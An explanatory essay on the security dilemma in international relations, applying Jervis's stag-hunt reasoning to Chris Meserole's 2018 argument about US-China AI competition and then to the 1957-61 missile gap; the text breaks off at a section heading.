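# How AI Competition Between Great Powers Can Become an Arms Race Nobody Intended

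## How rivals can arm against each other without wanting to

In international relations, a security dilemma arises when the steps a state takes for its own safety make a rival less safe, and the rival responds in kind. Both can end up with bigger forces, more suspicion and no more safety than before, even if each wanted only to be left alone. Scholars developed the idea with armies, navies and nuclear missiles in mind. In 2018, Chris Meserole applied it to the AI competition between the United States and China.

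The steps in question are ordinary. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) lists building armaments, putting forces on alert and forming new alliances. A person who fears burglars can put bars on the windows without alarming honest neighbours, but states seldom have such a harmless option. Britain between the world wars needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy able to do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. The British politician Ramsay MacDonald told the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. He may well have been sincere, but the ships were a threat regardless of his intentions.

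### Where the idea comes from

John Herz, a German-born political scientist, coined the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He started from anarchy, which in this field means only that no authority above states enforces rules on them. Groups living under anarchy worry about attack, so they gather power. This makes other groups less secure, so they prepare for the worst, and a vicious circle begins. In Herz's account, this can happen even if no group is aggressive.

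The English historian Herbert Butterfield reached much the same conclusion at the same time by different reasoning. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict*, a lecture at the University of Notre Dame, he argued that people in the middle of a war see only the enemy's sins. Long afterwards, he said, the historian often finds that each side was half right, one too wilful and the other too proud, and that behind the conflict lay "a terrible predicament". Booth and Wheeler (2008) argue in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* that Herz and Butterfield differed over where the fear comes from. Herz thought fear created a structure of conflict between groups, while Butterfield traced fear to people's inability to see how their own peaceful motives could look threatening from outside. Butterfield was also more pessimistic than Herz about remedies. He saw no prospect of leaders ever overcoming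 their mutual distrust, according to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), an article on Herz.

If either man had been wholly right, war between states would be more or less constant. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis asked why, then, we are not all dead. He answered that the dilemma varies in severity, and most later work builds on his account of what makes it better or worse.

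### The arithmetic of distrust

Jervis began with the stag hunt, a story he took from Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts. If one runs off after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, so they all do best if they all stay, but a hunter who doubts the others may do better to go for the rabbit.

The same story applies to two states that must each decide whether to arm before knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are what one state gets from each outcome, and its rival's table is identical.

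| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **State arms** | 3 | 2 |

Both states do best when neither arms. A state with these preferences is a security seeker, meaning it would choose restraint if it could be sure its rival would too. Suppose it is not sure, and believes the rival will arm with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 4 × (1 − *p*) + 0 × *p*, or 4 − 4*p*, and arming is worth 3 × (1 − *p*) + 2 × *p*, or 3 − *p*. Arming is the better choice when 3 − *p* is greater than 4 − 4*p*, which is true whenever *p* is greater than one third.

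If the state sees a 20 per cent chance that its rival will arm, restraint is worth 3.2 and arming 2.8, so it holds back. At 40 per cent, restraint is worth 2.4 and arming 2.6, so it arms, even though it still prefers mutual restraint to every other outcome and still thinks the rival will probably hold back.

The rival is making the same calculation. If it suspects that the first state sees more than a one-in-three chance of it arming, it has reason to arm too, and doing so would confirm the first state's doubts. Jervis pointed out that even talking about the problem can make it worse, because a hunter who voices his suspicions gives the others a reason to suspect him.

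The threshold depends heavily on the 0 in the table, the payoff for being the only state unarmed. If a state could survive that outcome fairly comfortably, and the payoff were 1, the threshold would rise from one third to one half. If being caught unarmed meant ruin, say −4, the threshold would fall to one in seven. Jervis thought the fear of being caught unarmed drove the dilemma more strongly than anything else, and he used it to explain why Britain and Austria behaved so differently after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor had shown itself. Austria could not wait because it had strong neighbours on every side, so it claimed a right to interfere in the affairs of the states around it, which made them less secure.

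Officials sometimes reason like this on paper. In 1903 W. G. Nicholson wrote a memorandum for the British government on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain built and Russia did not, Britain would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia built and Britain did not, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built, they would spend a good deal of money and be no better off, though Britain would have avoided the second outcome. So Nicholson favoured building. As Jervis noticed, Nicholson did not mention the fourth possibility, that neither side would build. Nicholson also called a railway's advantage defensive when it was British and offensive when it was Russian.

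If being ahead brings a real prize, arming alone could be worth 5 instead of 3, with the rest of the table unchanged. When the rival holds back, a state then gets 5 by arming and 4 by restraint. When the rival arms, the state gets 2 by arming and 0 by restraint. Arming is better either way, whatever the value of *p*, so both states arm and get 2 each when they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance does not help, because a state that fully believes its rival's promise of restraint still gains a point by arming.

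Each state would give up its ability to arm if the other did too, which is a case for agreements with inspection. Jervis added that the game becomes more like a stag hunt if the two expect to meet repeatedly, and that splitting one large bargain into many small ones lets each side see whether the other is complying before much is at stake. But whether arming alone is worth 3 or 5 makes a large practical difference, and with a new technology the people deciding may have no good way of knowing which it is.

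### Doubts about aims and doubts about power

That last doubt is different from doubt about what the rival will do. Uncertainty about intentions means not knowing what a rival wants or plans, and the game represents it mainly through *p*. Uncertainty about capabilities means not knowing how powerful the rival's technology is or how it will be used, which makes the numbers in the table uncertain.

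Britain in the mid-1930s had mostly the first kind. The government could see that Germany was rearming but was unsure what the new Nazi regime wanted. Booth and Wheeler describe a choice between confronting Germany, which might inflame a nationalism already stoked by the Treaty of Versailles, and accepting its new military status, which risked letting it get ahead. The American argument over the hydrogen bomb was closer to the second kind, because the two sides disagreed about what a lead would do. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough that even a Soviet lead would not endanger it. Supporters thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviets got the weapon first.

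Inspectors can count a rival's weapons, but they cannot vouch for a government that has not taken office yet. As Jervis observed, even leaders who are sincerely content with things as they are cannot bind their successors, or even themselves. Research into what a rival could do may also look like preparation to do it. Jervis's example is anti-submarine research in the 1970s. A state that relies on missile submarines needs such research to learn whether its own submarines are safe, but the same research would help it hunt the other side's.

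Whether a government means to escalate is a separate question from whether it wants security or advantage. Deliberate escalation is a step taken in order to raise the level of conflict. A government that builds forces to protect itself or to get ahead may raise the level of conflict without intending to, as Britain did with its navy. France escalated deliberately in 1799, even though its rulers, the Directory, sought no new conquests and wanted only to keep the Republic and its satellites safe. They attacked because they believed that only an offensive would break up the coalition against them. In either case, the rival can see the other side's forces but has to guess its intentions.

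### Two conditions that make it severe

Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two things. The first is the offence-defence balance, which is whether the technology of the day makes it easier and cheaper to attack or to defend. The second is whether an observer can tell offensive forces from defensive ones.

The offense-defense balance affects arms races by determining how much it costs to offset a rival's forces. Suppose one side spends an extra 100 on forces that could attack, and the other needs to spend only 50 to restore its safety. If that 50 worries the first side at all, it can offset it with 25, and the responses die away. If each side instead needs 150 to offset every 100, the responses grow to 150, 225, 338 and so on until one side runs out of money. The balance also affects crises. When striking first gives an advantage, a state that expects war has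 a reason to start it, and it knows that its rival has the same reason.

Leaders' beliefs about the balance between offense and defense matter more than the actual balance. Before 1914, European leaders concluded from Bismarck's quick, easy victories that attackers had the advantage. They spent heavily on arms, reacted sharply to each other's increases, and rushed to strike once war seemed likely. The war showed that trenches and machine guns favored defenders. Jervis wrote that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory.

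The second condition matters because a state that can buy purely defensive forces can make itself safer without making anyone else less safe. It can also show what kind of state it is by what it does not buy. Together the two conditions give four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Security seekers buy what aggressors buy, and striking first is tempting. | The dilemma operates, but rivals can often both be safe enough. |
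| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. A rival's purchases give warning. | Doubly stable. Security seekers have no reason to buy offensive forces. |

Jervis thought most of history belonged in the top right box. Europe before the First World War came close to the top left, though no case fitted it completely. He also argued that Europe in the first decade of the twentieth century would have been in the bottom right if its leaders had understood their own weapons. This is slightly at odds with his remark elsewhere in the article that nobody could have told offensive from defensive forces in Europe for most of the years between 1871 and 1914. But his main point still holds that a mistake about capabilities can put states that might have been fairly safe into the worst of the four boxes.

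Nuclear missiles show how much the second condition matters. A missile in a silo can destroy a city in retaliation or destroy the other side's missiles in a surprise attack, so watching a rival build silos reveals little about its plans. The submarine missiles of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and they couldn't be used to find other submarines, so neither side had a military need to respond when the other built more. Jervis conceded that it might respond anyway, because if either government believes that having more missiles brings political advantage, that belief will create the advantage in bargaining.

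Many people have doubted that weapons can be divided into offensive and defensive at all. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the wars, said a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Booth and Wheeler make a similar point about American missile defences, which Washington presented as protection against attacks from states such as Iran and North Korea. Critics replied that such defences are also very useful to a country with offensive weapons. John Simon, the British foreign secretary, answered Madariaga that some weapons clearly belong in one category or the other, even if the line between them is blurred. That is true of fortresses and heavy tanks, but much less true of technologies such as AI that armies, hospitals and banks can all use.

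In the newest and more sweeping objection, *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (2026), Sebastian Rosato argues that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost invariably causes them to compete. If so, Jervis's four boxes describe nearly the same situation. The Washington naval agreements of 1922 are a fair test. Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of America's, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, which left each side less able to attack the other. Great powers have therefore sometimes traded advantage for safety, though these two countries were at war by 1941. Rosato's supporters can call the agreements a pause, while Jervis's can say that they worked for as long as both governments were content with what they had.

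### Two explanations of the same build-up

Everything so far assumes that the rival mainly wants to be safe, but sometimes it has other aims. Jervis used the term "spiral model" for the account in which states that mainly want safety drive each other into build-ups through fear and misreading. In the opposing account, the deterrence model, the rival has expansionist aims and restraint invites it to advance. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, the political scientist Charles Glaser presents the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model, because frightened states can end up in a spiral even when they act rationally.

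The choice between the two models matters because they lead to nearly opposite advice. In *Fear Factor* (2024), Glaser writes that the standard prescription for dealing with a greedy state is to strengthen one's military advantages, signal resolve and weaken the adversary. The same measures make a frightened state more afraid. Mistaking a greedy state for a frightened one is at least as harmful. British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because they believed that the First World War had been an avoidable accident.

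The most visible evidence fits both accounts. A frightened state would arm after its neighbour did, and so would an aggressor that met resistance. The rival's complaints don't settle the question either. At the Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that any nation which thought the treaty was directed against it should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". But a complaint suggests guilt only if the rival already knows that the other side's intentions are peaceful, and whether it knows that is in doubt.

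Others have better evidence of a state's intentions when it buys more arms than its defence could need. In January 1939, Neville Chamberlain told Mussolini that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and rightly asked why it wanted more arms. But a Japanese spokesman at the 1930 London naval conference had reasoned in much the same way about the United States, which was insisting on a margin in heavy cruisers that would let it attack Japan. American naval officers agreed that the margin would give the United States that capability, but this did not show that Washington planned an attack.

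A more telling sign is how the rival responds to restraint. Jervis's insecure state reduces its arms when others conciliate it and replies in kind when they confront it. The deterrence model predicts that an expansionist state will accept the concession and continue as before. A rival's willingness to accept equal limits on both sides, including inspection, should also matter, because such limits benefit a state seeking security and hurt an expansionist one. Timing helps too, since a programme that was well under way before the other side acted can hardly be a reaction to it. Records of what officials told each other in private are also evidence, but they usually come out too late to help the people who had to decide. Butterfield trusted historians to settle the matter after the fighting ended, but Booth and Wheeler are less hopeful because historians continue to disagree.

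In the worst of Jervis's four cases, attack has the advantage and offensive preparations look like defensive ones. The evidence may then never clearly show whether a state is arming out of ambition or fear. Historians have long argued over whether Germany in 1914 was seeking world power or supporting a weakening ally. Jervis thought the question partly misleading because German leaders believed that attack had the advantage, so war looked like the best way both to expand and to keep what they had.

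### What counts as an arms race

An arms race is a build-up in which two or more rivals expand or improve their forces unusually fast and in response to each other. Two countries that modernise their armies at the usual pace are not in a race, and neither are two that spend heavily for unrelated reasons, such as a war somewhere else or a powerful arms industry at home. Showing that rivals are responding to each other is harder than showing that they are arming unusually fast, because it takes evidence of why each government acted as well as how much it spent.

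Scholars disagree on whether arms races cause wars. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before 1914 and then fought, while the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons for decades without fighting each other directly. It isn't obvious what either race contributed to the outcome, since states that expect a war tend to arm for it. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser suggests first asking whether the build-up was the best way for the state to protect itself. Sometimes a state's surroundings leave it no better option, and a war that follows is then hard to blame on a bad decision to arm. Glaser worries instead about races in which a state had a better option and armed anyway.

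## Chris Meserole's 2018 argument about AI

Chris Meserole's *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* appeared on 4 November 2018 in Lawfare, an American website on law and national security. Meserole was then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute that also published the essay. He complained that most writing on AI and war dealt with autonomous weapons, and that hardly anyone had asked how AI would affect relations between great powers. He argued that AI makes it harder for the United States and China to judge each other's strength, and that this doubt could push both into a build-up that leaves neither safer.

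### The debate in 2017 and 2018

People were making large claims about AI at the time. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". Elon Musk warned that unchecked AI could set off a third world war. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, wanted the United States to have a national AI strategy, as it once had for space. China already had one, a 2017 plan that called AI a "major strategic opportunity" and aimed at a first-mover advantage. The political scientist Michael Horowitz collected these statements in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the nearest thing to a predecessor of Meserole's essay.

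Meserole described the mood of the time in January 2025, at Brookings' public discussion *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, had alarmed people who expected Go to be one of the hardest things for a machine to master. If AI was improving that fast, they had to worry about its more dangerous uses too. He remembered talk of an arms race in both Beijing and Washington, very little trust, and hardly any contact between the two sides on the subject.

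Specialists were only beginning to organise the field. In July 2018 Remco Zwetsloot published the first version of a *Syllabus* (2018) on AI and international security for people new to one subject or both. That month, *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, covered possible uses of AI in fields from cybersecurity to diplomacy. A September workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, for which Loss (2018) prepared an *Annotated Bibliography*, was about whether AI would force governments to rethink nuclear deterrence. In October Kroenig and Kazteridis's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) compared American and Chinese advantages. Much of this work was about what AI could do or who was ahead, while Meserole wrote about what happens when neither side can tell.

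### The argument in steps

Meserole didn't number his steps, but they come out roughly like this:

1. A state that is unsure of a rival's military intentions and capabilities has good reason to build up its own forces.
2. The rival may take this precaution for aggression and respond in kind, and the two can end up in a war that neither wanted.
3. Major new military technologies make this worse, because at first nobody knows how armies will use them or how powerful they will be.
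4. AI raises both of these doubts.
5. The United States and China are the leading producers of AI, and they already distrust each other.
6. AI is therefore likely to worsen the security dilemma between them.
7. Commercial companies drive the development of AI, and the market for their products tells each country something about what the other can do.
8. Cutting off trade in AI would destroy that information and cost a great deal. Completely open trade would make each country depend on a rival it doesn't trust.
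9. The two countries should therefore restrict trade in a few critical technologies and share information about those.

The first two steps come from Herz and Jervis. Meserole added the claim about AI in step 4 and the claim about markets in step 7, and his conclusions in steps 6 and 9 depend on these claims.

### How AI will be used, and how powerful it will be

Meserole's example of uncertainty about how a technology will be used comes from the 1930s, when every major power knew roughly what radar, aircraft and mechanised artillery could do. Nobody was sure how they would work together in battle until Germany overran Poland and France.

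He thought AI would produce the same doubt much more widely because it is an enabling technology, used in many weapons and civilian systems, rather than a weapon itself. Versions of tanks, artillery, aircraft and submarines could already find targets and manoeuvre by themselves. Armed forces were also putting AI into command centres and supply systems. Meserole asked what swarms of unmanned submarines would do to naval warfare, and what would happen once engineers designed weapons around AI instead of adding it to existing ones. He had no answers, and he thought they were partly beside the point, because having to ask such questions already gives planners a reason to worry.

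He was even less sure how powerful AI would become. Its progress depends on algorithms, data and computing power, and all three had been improving at a fairly steady exponential rate. Meserole concluded that forecasts would be fairly reliable in the short run but not in the long run. He didn't spell out the arithmetic, but if two analysts disagree only about whether computing power doubles every 12 months or every 18, their forecasts for one year ahead are 2 times today's level and about 1.6 times, which is close enough for most planning. Their forecasts for ten years ahead are 1,024 times today's level and about 100 times.

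That assumes the trend continues, and Meserole listed several things that might break it. One was better transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another. Others were neuromorphic chips, which loosely imitate the brain's structure, and quantum computers. He admitted that experts disagreed about whether quantum computers suited the most common kinds of machine learning, but he thought they might be very good at searching the enormous number of moves open to a swarm of drones.

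His precedent for this second doubt was the early Cold War, when each superpower feared that the other would build more powerful missiles.

### Horowitz's version

Horowitz had published his article in the Texas National Security Review about six months earlier. He also called AI an enabler, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile, but he was mainly interested in who would gain from it. He thought that depended more on organisations than on inventions. For example, the British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but used it mostly to launch spotter planes for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, realised that a carrier could serve as a floating airfield.

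Horowitz considered two possible futures. In one, military AI is close to commercial AI, so it spreads quickly and a lead doesn't last. In the other, the important military systems have no civilian equivalent, or need more computing power than most countries can afford. These systems spread slowly, and whoever gets them first keeps an advantage. He expected security dilemmas in both cases. If AI spreads slowly, countries will hurry for fear of falling behind for good. If it spreads quickly, they will feel they have to race just to keep up.

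The stag hunt suggests that AI is more dangerous if it spreads slowly than if it spreads quickly. If it spreads slowly, being the only state without it could be ruinous, so even a slight suspicion of the rival is reason to arm. If it spreads quickly, a state that falls behind can catch up, so it can wait for stronger evidence. Horowitz's case for a dilemma in both futures therefore depends heavily on his claim that progress in AI is hard to measure. Countries can't watch an algorithm improve the way they can watch a shipyard build an aircraft carrier, so he expected them to "assume the worst of their potential rivals".

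This is very close to Meserole's view, but the two men drew different lessons from the fact that companies develop most AI. Horowitz thought it meant that AI would probably spread, while Meserole thought it meant that each side could see some of what the other had. Horowitz also thought that comparing AI to the space race could help the United States if it got the government to act, whereas Meserole wanted to keep the race small.

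### What Meserole wanted the two countries to do

Meserole suggested fairly cheap ways to reduce uncertainty about how a rival would use AI. Each military could run war games and use red teams, groups of its own people who play the enemy, to think of surprising tactics before it met them in battle. Each could also publicly demonstrate its capabilities. He cited a Chinese navy test of more than 50 drones, which he thought made it clearer how China might use such weapons. He didn't discuss whether a display like this may also frighten those watching.

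Doubt about how powerful AI would become was harder to deal with, and here he turned to trade. He saw three options.

| | What the two countries would do | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full cooperation** | Trade freely in commercial AI and set up joint bodies to monitor military uses | Less doubt about military capabilities | Each depends more on technology from the other |
| **Full competition** | Put strict export controls on AI hardware and software, and build up AI at home | Less dependence on the rival | Enormous costs, and more doubt once markets stop providing information |
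| **A mix** | Control selected hardware and software, and set up channels to share information about it | Lower costs and limited dependence | "Too clever by half", especially if governments pick the controls ad hoc |

He called full cooperation a non-starter because the two countries were too suspicious of each other to accept it. Full competition wasn't feasible either, since neither could afford to separate its supply chains completely, at least not soon. That left a mix of the two, which he called the "least worst option".

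To keep the controls from becoming arbitrary, Meserole suggested distinguishing between producing AI and using it. The two countries could trade AI applications fairly freely while strictly limiting exports of the hardware needed to make them. He had neuromorphic chips and quantum computers in mind.

Meserole wanted to restrict trade in new hardware, even though he expected some of the biggest surprises to come from it. By his own reasoning, each country would then know least about the technology it was most unsure of. The bilateral channels were meant to make up for the lost information, but they would have to work between governments too suspicious to trade freely. In his favour, telling a rival roughly what a chip can do takes less trust than selling it the chip.

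### How much markets reveal

The claim about markets has held up fairly well for commercial AI. When a company releases a model, its rivals and their governments can test it. In May 2026, a US Commerce Department analysis put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. No one could estimate the capabilities of a secret weapon nearly as exactly. The analysis came after years of American controls on chips, so restricting hardware does not necessarily hide what a country's models can do.

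Horowitz pointed out, however, that software for coordinating a battle may have no commercial counterpart, so other countries can't learn about it from products on the market. At best, then, markets help countries judge how powerful AI is, but they reveal little about how an army will use it.

It is also unclear whether information calms anyone. In July 2023, in the Brookings discussion *The geopolitics of generative AI*, Meserole gave his account of why Washington had turned to controls. He said American officials had long assumed that China would support the international order as it grew richer from technology, and that it would not catch up. Both assumptions failed within two or three years of Xi Jinping taking power. Against the second assumption, he mentioned Chinese translation and computer vision systems that had outperformed anything in the United States or Europe at the time.

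On this account, Washington became more competitive partly because American strategists could see that Chinese systems were good. Meserole could reasonably reply that the strategists feared future systems. In the same discussion, he said that the Pentagon could no longer assume its technology would stay ahead. Clear evidence about today's systems can make tomorrow's look more threatening. But if that is right, open markets can feed the rivalry as well as restrain it, and Meserole considered only the restraining effect in his 2018 essay.

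### From doubt to arming

In the classic security dilemma, a state arms because it is unsure what its rival will do. Meserole did say that the United States and China were increasingly unsure of each other's intentions, but nearly everything he said about AI itself concerns capabilities. If Washington were certain that Beijing only wanted to be left alone, it would have little reason to fear a mysterious Chinese drone swarm. The distrust must therefore have another source, but Meserole takes it as given.

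That doesn't refute the argument. Meserole wrote that AI would "exacerbate" existing dilemmas, and he never claimed it would create one between friends. Distrust between the United States and China was also a safe assumption in 2018. But the objection does mean that reducing doubt about AI would not resolve the underlying quarrel.

A harder problem with the step from doubt to arming is that doubt about a payoff doesn't always change what a state does. Take a state with the stag-hunt payoffs that sees a 30 per cent chance that its rival will arm. If it knows that being the only one unarmed is worth 0, it arms only when that chance is above one third, so it holds back. If it thinks the payoff is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the average is still 0, so the threshold is the same and the state still holds back. But if it thinks the payoff is equally likely to be 1 or −4, the average falls to −1.5,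 the threshold falls to about 22 per cent, and the state arms.

So doubt about capabilities leads to arming when the possible harm is much greater than the possible benefit, or when governments plan for the worst case instead of the average. Meserole relied on the first condition when he wrote that a rival might gain an "insurmountable" military edge, and Horowitz relied on the second. Supporters of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb reasoned in much the same way, so the assumption isn't far-fetched. But neither man showed that officials in Washington or Beijing were thinking like this about AI.

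Doubt could also make governments more careful. Armed forces don't want weapons that fail, and Horowitz expected them to use AI only where it was at least as effective or reliable as what they already had. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar, said at the 2025 Brookings discussion that war games with American experts had taught him how uncertain AI on the battlefield was. He concluded that countries should show restraint in developing military AI as well as in using it. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that, for AI in general, no amount of intelligence or investment can remove the uncertainty about which approaches will succeed, which makes a strategy of finishing first look like a gamble.

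The best reply is that a government can be careful about using a technology but still develop it, refusing to send an unreliable system into battle while paying for years of research as insurance against a rival's success. The rival sees the research and has reason to do its own. In 2025 Meserole added another reason why caution may not last. If each side believes that the other doesn't understand how AI can fail and isn't bothering with safeguards, each has an incentive to cut corners too. Safety is then like the stag hunt, because each side's willingness to be careful depends on whether it expects the other to be careful.

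### Missing evidence

The essay contains no evidence of how either government had reacted to the other's AI. It mentions China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, its interest in quantum computing and its drone test, but none of these shows that Beijing was responding to Washington. It also does not describe what the United States was doing. These omissions are serious because an arms race requires rivals to respond to each other.

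Horowitz looked at American spending in 2018 and found little sign of a race. Senior officers talked about AI a great deal, but the budget did not yet reflect this. The US Navy had chosen to fund the MQ-25, a drone for refuelling crewed aircraft, instead of an advanced armed drone based on the experimental X-47B.

Meserole was warning about what AI might do, at a time when armed forces were only starting to use it, so he couldn't cite events that hadn't happened yet. A scholarly article on the same theme, *Artificial Intelligence & Future Warfare*, agreed that uncertainties created by the rapid spread of AI could become a source of great-power rivalry. But agreement among scholars is not evidence about governments, and later events are a better test of the argument than anything available in 2018.

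### The wrong hardware

Meserole expected the important hardware to be neuromorphic and quantum. He mentioned graphics processors, which already ran most AI, only in passing. Those were the chips that Washington and Beijing later fought over.

He was still interested in the more exotic hardware in 2022, when he co-wrote the policy brief *Succeeding in the AI Competition with China* (Brandt, Kreps and colleagues, 2022). The brief recommended investing in neuromorphic and optical computing, and warned that a breakthrough in quantum machine learning might let China leapfrog the United States. By July 2023 he was much more cautious, saying it was too early to know which parts of a quantum computer would be critical, or even where the United States had an advantage. He called trying to project far beyond the current state of the art "a bit of a fool's errand". He pointed instead to ASML, a Dutch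 company that makes the machines used to etch the most advanced chips, because no other company could replace it.

His mistaken forecast about hardware is good evidence for his claim that nobody could predict AI reliably over the long run. His 2018 essay doesn't mention the transformer, a new design for AI models. By his own 2023 account, the Chinese systems that had pulled ahead later fell two or three years behind because China had invested less in transformers.

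The principle of controlling hardware but not applications can still hold despite the error, since it works just as well for graphics processors as for quantum computers. A bigger difficulty is that governments may be unable to stop at hardware. In 2023 Meserole himself thought they would not. He said the United States was withholding chips to keep China from being able to train powerful models, so it made little sense to let American firms invest in Chinese chipmakers or let Chinese firms rent the same chips through cloud services abroad. He added that Washington would eventually have to consider restricting the models themselves, perhaps including openly released ones. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) wrote that the United States had set up a de facto licensing regime for American AI models.

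The line between using AI and producing it has also become harder to draw. In a technique called distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a more powerful "teacher" model, which transfers some of the teacher's abilities. A customer who is only supposed to use a model can therefore help produce another one. In testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026, published as *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), Meserole warned that foreign rivals could use distillation to speed up their own AI and then use it against the United States. Distillation undermines the assumption in his 2018 proposal that selling AI applications would do little to help buyers make their own.

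### Whether Meserole has changed his mind

Meserole later directed Brookings' work on AI and, according to FAS's *Chris Meserole*, organised an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and national security. He now runs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by leading American AI companies. He did not retract the essay in his 2025 remarks or his 2026 testimony, but his emphasis has changed.

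The 2022 brief is the furthest from the 2018 argument. It says that China seeks a strategic advantage over the United States and wants to strengthen its illiberal model of government at home and abroad. This is closer to the deterrence model than to an account of states acting out of fear. An official in Beijing might have mistaken the brief's advice on how to "outpace China" for aggression, as the 2018 essay says rivals can do with precautions. But Meserole was one of five authors, and the recommendations were milder than the tone. They included export controls tailored to advanced military technology, more frequent talks between experts, and exchanges between American and Chinese researchers on AI safety.

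In 2023 Meserole discussed a problem the essay had left out, uncertainty about where an attack came from. After drones attacked the Abqaiq oil facilities in Saudi Arabia, their origin was at first unclear, though investigators eventually traced them to Iran. Meserole expected autonomous weapons to produce more incidents like this, and he called for confidence-building measures to keep the confusion from starting or widening a war.

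By January 2025 he was talking more about intentions. He repeated the essay's account of how an arms race starts, but when an audience member asked whether the two countries were destined for one, he said it depended on the definition. He expected both to keep investing, but said it mattered more how each perceived the other's activity and whether it understood the purpose. This partly answers the objection that the essay leaned too heavily on capabilities.

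His approach to war games also changed. In 2018 he suggested that each military run its own, which can prepare a country for surprises but gives its rival no information. The unofficial dialogue instead put Americans and Chinese on mixed teams. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of the scenarios, wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. She found that the scenarios each side proposed also showed what it feared most.

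The 2026 testimony bears less on the essay's main argument. Meserole told the committee that he would not advocate particular policies, so his silence on trade with China proves little. The information channels he praised mostly linked American companies with each other and with their own government. He did return to forecasting, and his example fits what he wrote in 2018 about the short run. In early 2025, researchers predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60 per cent to 87 per cent in a year. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80 per cent, and Anthropic soon reported 93 per cent for its Mythos model.

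Many policymakers were surprised anyway. Meserole thought they shouldn't have been, since the trend had been visible for nearly two years. In 2018 he had treated uncertainty as something better information would reduce, but this time the information was public and people in government had missed it.

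## The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

Between 1957 and 1961, many American officials and politicians believed that the Soviet Union was about to overtake the United States in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one country to the other. They called the expected Soviet lead the missile gap. In mid-1961, the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers and the United States had 42 ICBMs. Meserole cited the superpowers' fear of each other's missiles as a precedent for AI. The missile gap is an unusually easy part of that history to check because the American government has declassified both its forecasts and its later counts.

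### Sputnik and the first forecasts

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an ICBM. On 4 October it put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit, and it launched a much heavier one a month later. American analysts thought the missile and the satellites used the same main rocket stages, so the satellite launches also looked like evidence that the missile worked.

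In December 1957, the American intelligence agencies judged in the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* that Moscow might be developing ICBMs on a "crash" basis. They expected it to have up to ten ICBMs some time between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 two or three years after the first ten. Washington reacted quickly. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study by Bird and Bird from the CIA and the Kennedy Library, counts about a dozen strategic weapon programmes that the government started or sped up at the same time.

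The analysts meant the figures of 100 and 500 as some measure of what the Soviets could produce and deploy, not as predictions. They had picked the numbers arbitrarily, according to footnotes in the State Department's text of *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*. The analysts repeated the figures in August 1958 with slightly later dates. They had no direct evidence that the Soviets were preparing to produce or deploy the missiles. Neil McElroy, the secretary of defence, nevertheless told Congress in 1959 that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States.

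### Khrushchev's bluff

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, tried to make such forecasts believable. On 5 February 1959, while he was pressing the Western powers over Berlin, he announced that "we have organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". According to *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), the agency's analysts studied his claims for months and in June accepted mass production as a fact.

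The Americans had some reason to believe Khrushchev. The announcement of August 1957 had been true, and analysts had noted that year that Soviet claims of this kind usually had some basis in fact. But his missile, which the Americans called the SS-6, worked better as a space rocket than as a weapon. It weighed about 500,000 pounds, needed an enormous amount of supporting equipment, and could not be kept fueled for long. American analysts later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor.

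Khrushchev wanted his rivals to misread his forces, whereas in the classic security dilemma the misreading is accidental. His bluff was partly meant to deter an attack by the United States, which had more than 1,700 bombers, but he also used it to press his demand for a German peace treaty on his own terms.

### Looking for missiles

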